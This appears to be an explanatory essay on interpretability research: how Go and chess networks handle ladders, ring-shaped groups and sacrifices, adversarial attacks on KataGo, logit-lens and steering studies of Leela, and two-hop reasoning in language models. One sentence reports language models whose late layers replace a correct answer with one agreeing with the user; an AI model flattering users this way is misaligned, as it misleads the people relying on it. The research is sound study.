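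In 2023, Haoxing Du examined how Leela Zero, a Go network separate from the chess network Leela, handles ladders without search. On 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the attacker's ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when a stone blocked it. Du then patched one board-sized channel at a time and found that a single channel in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference. Leela Zero is convolutional, and information can move only two points per layer, so it detects the blocking stone almost as early as it can.

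This channel doesn't detect ladders, though. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations barely changed. It also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and the others appear to have similar channels. The network judged ladders much less accurately when they began with unusually few or many stones. A general procedure for following a ladder would work in any direction and from any starting length. Leela Zero's rules are still much broader than a list of positions, because convolution applies the same filters across the whole board.

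### Groups that form a circle

A stronger Go program, KataGo, has a more serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has built. KataGo doesn't detect the danger and loses the whole ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack wins more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and an amateur can learn to use it.

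KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of a convolutional network can pass information only between nearby points, so the network might count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a large ring the total can go round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has three liberties, going round twice would give a count of six.

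Wu was more than 70% confident that this hypothesis was broadly right but had no direct evidence from inside the network. The best support comes from edited boards, where breaking the ring made the misjudgement disappear, even when the inner group remained surrounded and most other features of the position stayed the same. Wu also estimated that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training rarely rewards a network for learning a more complicated count.

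Convolution can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also worked on a Go program that the researchers trained using a vision transformer. Its attention layers can each carry information across the whole board. The transformer may have learned a similar faulty count for another reason, such as the rarity of rings in training, or the hypothesis may be wrong about the counting.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as starting points for a small fraction of its training games. Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, including the same group with different numbers of liberties. Over the next six months, the original attack became much less successful.

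*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network. Wu added positions from that attack to the training too, but another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo's search examined 65,536 positions per move. The new attacks changed the shapes inside the ring, which makes little difference to the best play.

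We should expect this if each round of training added exceptions for particular shapes. But the same results could occur if KataGo had only partly learned a general way to count, so we can't tell from win rates which explanation is right. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### What would distinguish rules from an algorithm

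A collection of local rules should produce errors where a rule stops applying or where several rules are wrong together. Errors on ring-shaped groups in Go fit this prediction, but a single counting procedure that assumes groups have no loops would also produce them. The evidence from Othello-GPT is suggestive. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Late positions result from many flips, which give faulty rules more chances to cause errors. But these positions also have few legal moves, so the increase alone doesn't show which rules failed.

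A version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games makes a more revealing error. Earlier research, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that it can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both lead to the same board. An algorithm that used only the current board couldn't do this. The version trained on random games passed the same test, so the training data matter as well as the network's design.

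As the problem gets larger, the number of components should also grow faster for a collection of rules than for a single algorithm. Counted the same way, a 16 by 16 Othello board would have 10,780 patterns (about 42 per square), compared with 1,036 (about 16 per square) on the ordinary board. The total alone would be misleading, because a transformer that evaluates every possible move at once may need a separate copy of even a general procedure for each square. But the number of components per square should grow much less if each copy can follow a line of any length.

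The most direct test is to try larger boards or longer numbers. In Sokoban, for example, a network solved a level much larger than any it had trained on. Othello-GPT can't be tested this way because it has no input for squares outside the ordinary board. Llama3-8B can receive numbers above 1,000, but it splits them into several tokens, so a failure might come from the new format rather than from missing rules.

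Researchers can instead withhold cases within the usual range from training. For example, they could remove every game in which five enemy discs on one particular diagonal make a move legal, while keeping games with the same pattern on other diagonals. A network with a separate rule for each pattern should fail to recognise the move on the withheld diagonal, whereas a network that applies one rule to all lines should find it. If a network recognised the pattern only when the mirror-image diagonal had remained in training, it would be using the same rules for those two diagonals but not for the whole board.

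## When a network computes the relation and then answers by something else

A relational computation can affect a network's answer without deciding it, although researchers who find one often assume that it does decide the answer. Patching can seem to confirm this assumption by showing that the computation has an effect. Suppose look-ahead in a chess network adds 2 to the logit of a winning sacrifice, while a learned penalty for giving up pieces subtracts 3. Patching would detect the look-ahead, but the network might still play a different move.

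Jenner and colleagues could not observe this in Leela because they studied only puzzles it solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated their tests on puzzles where the right move ranks first partway through the network but not at the output.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues found such puzzles with their adapted logit lens, which drops whatever the later layers would add but keeps their rescaling. Leela rescales the residual stream twice in every layer:

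h′(ℓ) = Norm(α h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)))

h(ℓ) = Norm(α h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ)))

Norm brings each vector to a standard size and applies learned scales. The constant α is about 2.34. The lens sets Attn and MLP to zero for the later layers. The researchers did not train a separate decoder for each layer to predict the final output, because that would penalise the disagreements they wanted to study.

They call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move has the highest probability at some intermediate depth but not at the output. They kept forgotten puzzles only if Leela also gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. From about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, filtered much as in the original look-ahead study, they got 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

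The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. The right first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela ranks a quiet move first. The filter alone doesn't explain the link with sacrifices, because in a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

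In one forgotten puzzle, Black can sacrifice a rook on g4 and win more material in return. The sacrifice's probability stayed between 72% and 88% from layer 4 to layer 12, counting from 0, then fell to 61% at layer 13 and 12% at the output, where a safer rook move rose to 40%. According to Stockfish, the sacrifice leaves Black ahead by about six pawns, while the safer move leaves the game roughly even.

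In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention part, so the last feed-forward part, the final step before the output, displaced it. Since that part can't bring in information from other squares, it must have changed the weight given to information already on each square.

Across both sets, though, the last layer as a whole corrects about 5,500 answers and spoils about 3,800. Without it, Leela would choose the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it now solves. Selecting puzzles that Leela gets wrong picks out the cases where this generally useful layer fails.

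### Whether the look-ahead still works

All three lines of evidence for look-ahead also appear in the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, patching the third move's landing square lowered the right move's log odds further than 95% of patches to random squares did. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle, cutting the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela was still using information about the later move, even though it gave another first move a higher probability.

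However, a move can rank first partway through the network without any look-ahead. With fifteen layers, simple rules have many chances to pick the right move by luck, and a rule that favours checks and captures would often succeed here because most of the solutions are checks or captures. In one puzzle that Leela eventually solves, layers 9 and 10 ranked a queen check first, even though it just loses the queen.

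To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still first at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights together. When they also cut the corresponding link in a second head, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that cut the strongest other link in each head.

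So the intermediate answer often depends on look-ahead rather than luck. In more than half of these puzzles the cuts did not show this dependence, but the figures are lower bounds because the information can also take other routes. These tests are of the same kinds as the earlier ones, so they also don't rule out the rival explanation that Leela recognises patterns spanning several moves.

Leela's estimates of the solver's winning chances are another reason for caution. They averaged 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the right move was played, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. If Leela had fully worked out the win beforehand, we might expect a higher first estimate.

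Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the moves Leela is likely to play. They averaged its estimates after each legal move, weighted by the move's probability, and got a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The low estimate is therefore consistent with a network that has found the right move but will probably play another, though it would also be consistent with one that never established that the move wins.

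### A preference for safe play

To find out what displaces the right moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation terms, such as the safety of one's own king and the threats each side makes. For each term, they averaged the change that every legal move would cause, weighted by the move's probability at that layer:

preference = Σ (probability of move × change in term)

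Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 40. The layer's preference for king safety is the weighted average of these changes, 14 − 12 = 2. If a later layer gives the first move 90% and the second 10%, the preference rises to 18 − 4 = 14.

In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, Leela's early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Its late layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The late layers' preference matches the kind of mistake Leela makes in forgotten puzzles, but this does not show that the preference causes the mistakes.

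They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs. For each term, they calculated the direction v that would most increase the final preference for it, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then changed the vector h at every square to

h′ = h + s × (average length of h) × v

where s sets the strength and a negative s weakens the preference. The best result came from making Leela care less about the opponent's threats at layer 13. This raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles that they had not used to choose the strength. With s fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 additional puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

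Random vectors had much less effect, but the experiments with pins showed that they are a weak control. The comparison with other chess concepts is more informative. In each of 200 random splits of the puzzles, the researchers chose the best term, layer and strength on one half, and the term was always related to safety.

But steering may also work by making Leela more aggressive in general. With steering, Leela solved 34.4% of the puzzles where no layer, intermediate or final, had ranked the solution first. Also, 98.3% of the solutions to forgotten puzzles start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a push towards such moves should help even if it has nothing to do with safety.

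Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how well each of 31 terms separates these types of move from other candidates. Terms that separated them better were also somewhat better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicted, but the safety of one's own king was only slightly better. So a preference for particular types of move explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

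Steering in an early layer gives further evidence of competition. Of the steering goals tried at layer 2, making the opponent's king more vulnerable helped most, raising the solve rate to 92.1%. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the right move's score changed little through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of its gain appeared in the last layer. This suggests that steering weakened the late preference rather than helping Leela find the solution.

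Like HANS, the puzzles cover only half of the comparison we need, because the aggressive move is nearly always right. We could add positions where an extra defender makes the same sacrifice fail. If steering only removes an obstacle to look-ahead, Leela should still reject those sacrifices. If it makes Leela favor sacrifices in general, Leela should start playing them too.

Stockfish's terms are also only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and nobody has described how Leela's last layers implement the preference. Forgotten puzzles occur in several other Leela networks, but the tests of look-ahead and steering cover only one network.

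### What training would have rewarded

Training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the right move rather than the safe one. Its policy network learns to match how often a search program visits each move, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

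They conclude that the positions most likely never occurred in training, and that Leela applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. That makes the preference a shortcut, although it determines the move in the last layers, not in the early ones where we might expect a simple cue.

Search also corrects most of these errors when Leela plays as a full engine. It chose the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after examining up to 8 positions and in 99.1% after up to 2,048. A network that answers without search lacks this correction. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar cases in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but the late layers replace it with one that matches false examples in the prompt or agrees with the user.

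### Two-step questions in language models

Language models can reach the same answer by different routes when a question combines two facts. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model could first retrieve John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono, or it could use a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono, learned from texts that mention both. Some associations give the right answer by luck. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer "the United States" just because she is American.

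*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls it unclear whether models split such questions into steps or store the combined relation. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found evidence of both. They gave a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3 ten examples of a task, then a new item to answer without writing out any steps. In cases where the model got both single steps and the combined question right, they used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result.

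When the model correctly gave the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the English opposite usually became readable partway through the network. But when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never became readable. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate result explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model worked through the intermediate fact.

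The lens can miss information stored in a form that the output stage can't use, but a second decoding method gave similar results. The direct route was also more common in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's representation, such as that of the film's title, brought it close to the answer's representation. This relationship explained 65% of the variation between tasks, as we would expect if training had stored some combined relations as single associations.

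The two routes can also operate together. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits that combine the two facts alongside circuits that take a shortcut.

### Removing the direct association

Balesni and colleagues ruled out direct associations by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts never appeared in the same training text. For 450 such pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, to teach the models how to answer questions of that kind. They tested the models on another 243 pairs.

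The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. One possible reason is that a transformer can't use the first fact to look up the second if it stores the second in an earlier layer. But facts stored at random depths should be in the right order about half the time, and forcing Llama 3 to store them in that order didn't help.

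The result changed when only the first fact was invented. The researchers trained Llama 3 on facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked it who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out steps. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the real ones, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it should have been able to recall both. No text could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts internally.

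Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined why a network can fail to combine two facts that it can recall separately. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts, but included only some of these facts in two-step questions. The network learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact came from the group used in those training questions. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the network could recall the second fact on its own.

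The logit lens showed the intermediate result forming by layer 5. The researchers then replaced its representation with one from a different fact about the same thing. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, even when the replacement came from a fact it had not been trained to combine with others. The lower layers therefore produced the intermediate result in a consistent form.

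The failures came from the upper layers, which had never learned to look up the unpractised facts from an intermediate result because, in a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training only the upper layers on those facts, presented as activations instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-step questions.

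This failure differs from Leela's because no competing preference overrides the intermediate result. In both cases, though, a wrong answer does not prove that the computation is missing, because the network can carry out part or even all of it and still fail to turn the result into the right answer.

Other two-step failures don't depend on memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt: three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Even models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Changing the wording or the answer format made no difference.

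The strongest commercial models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, because he died at 86, but few texts are likely to connect the two. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

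These models can therefore combine facts internally, but they may still use a direct association when one is available. To find out which route produced a particular answer, a researcher could replace the representation of John Lennon in the question about "Imagine" with that of Elvis Presley. A model that relies on the intermediate fact should switch to Priscilla Presley, while one that relies on the association should still answer Yoko Ono. If it uses both routes, both names should score high. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model may have looked up Lennon's wife in an earlier layer.
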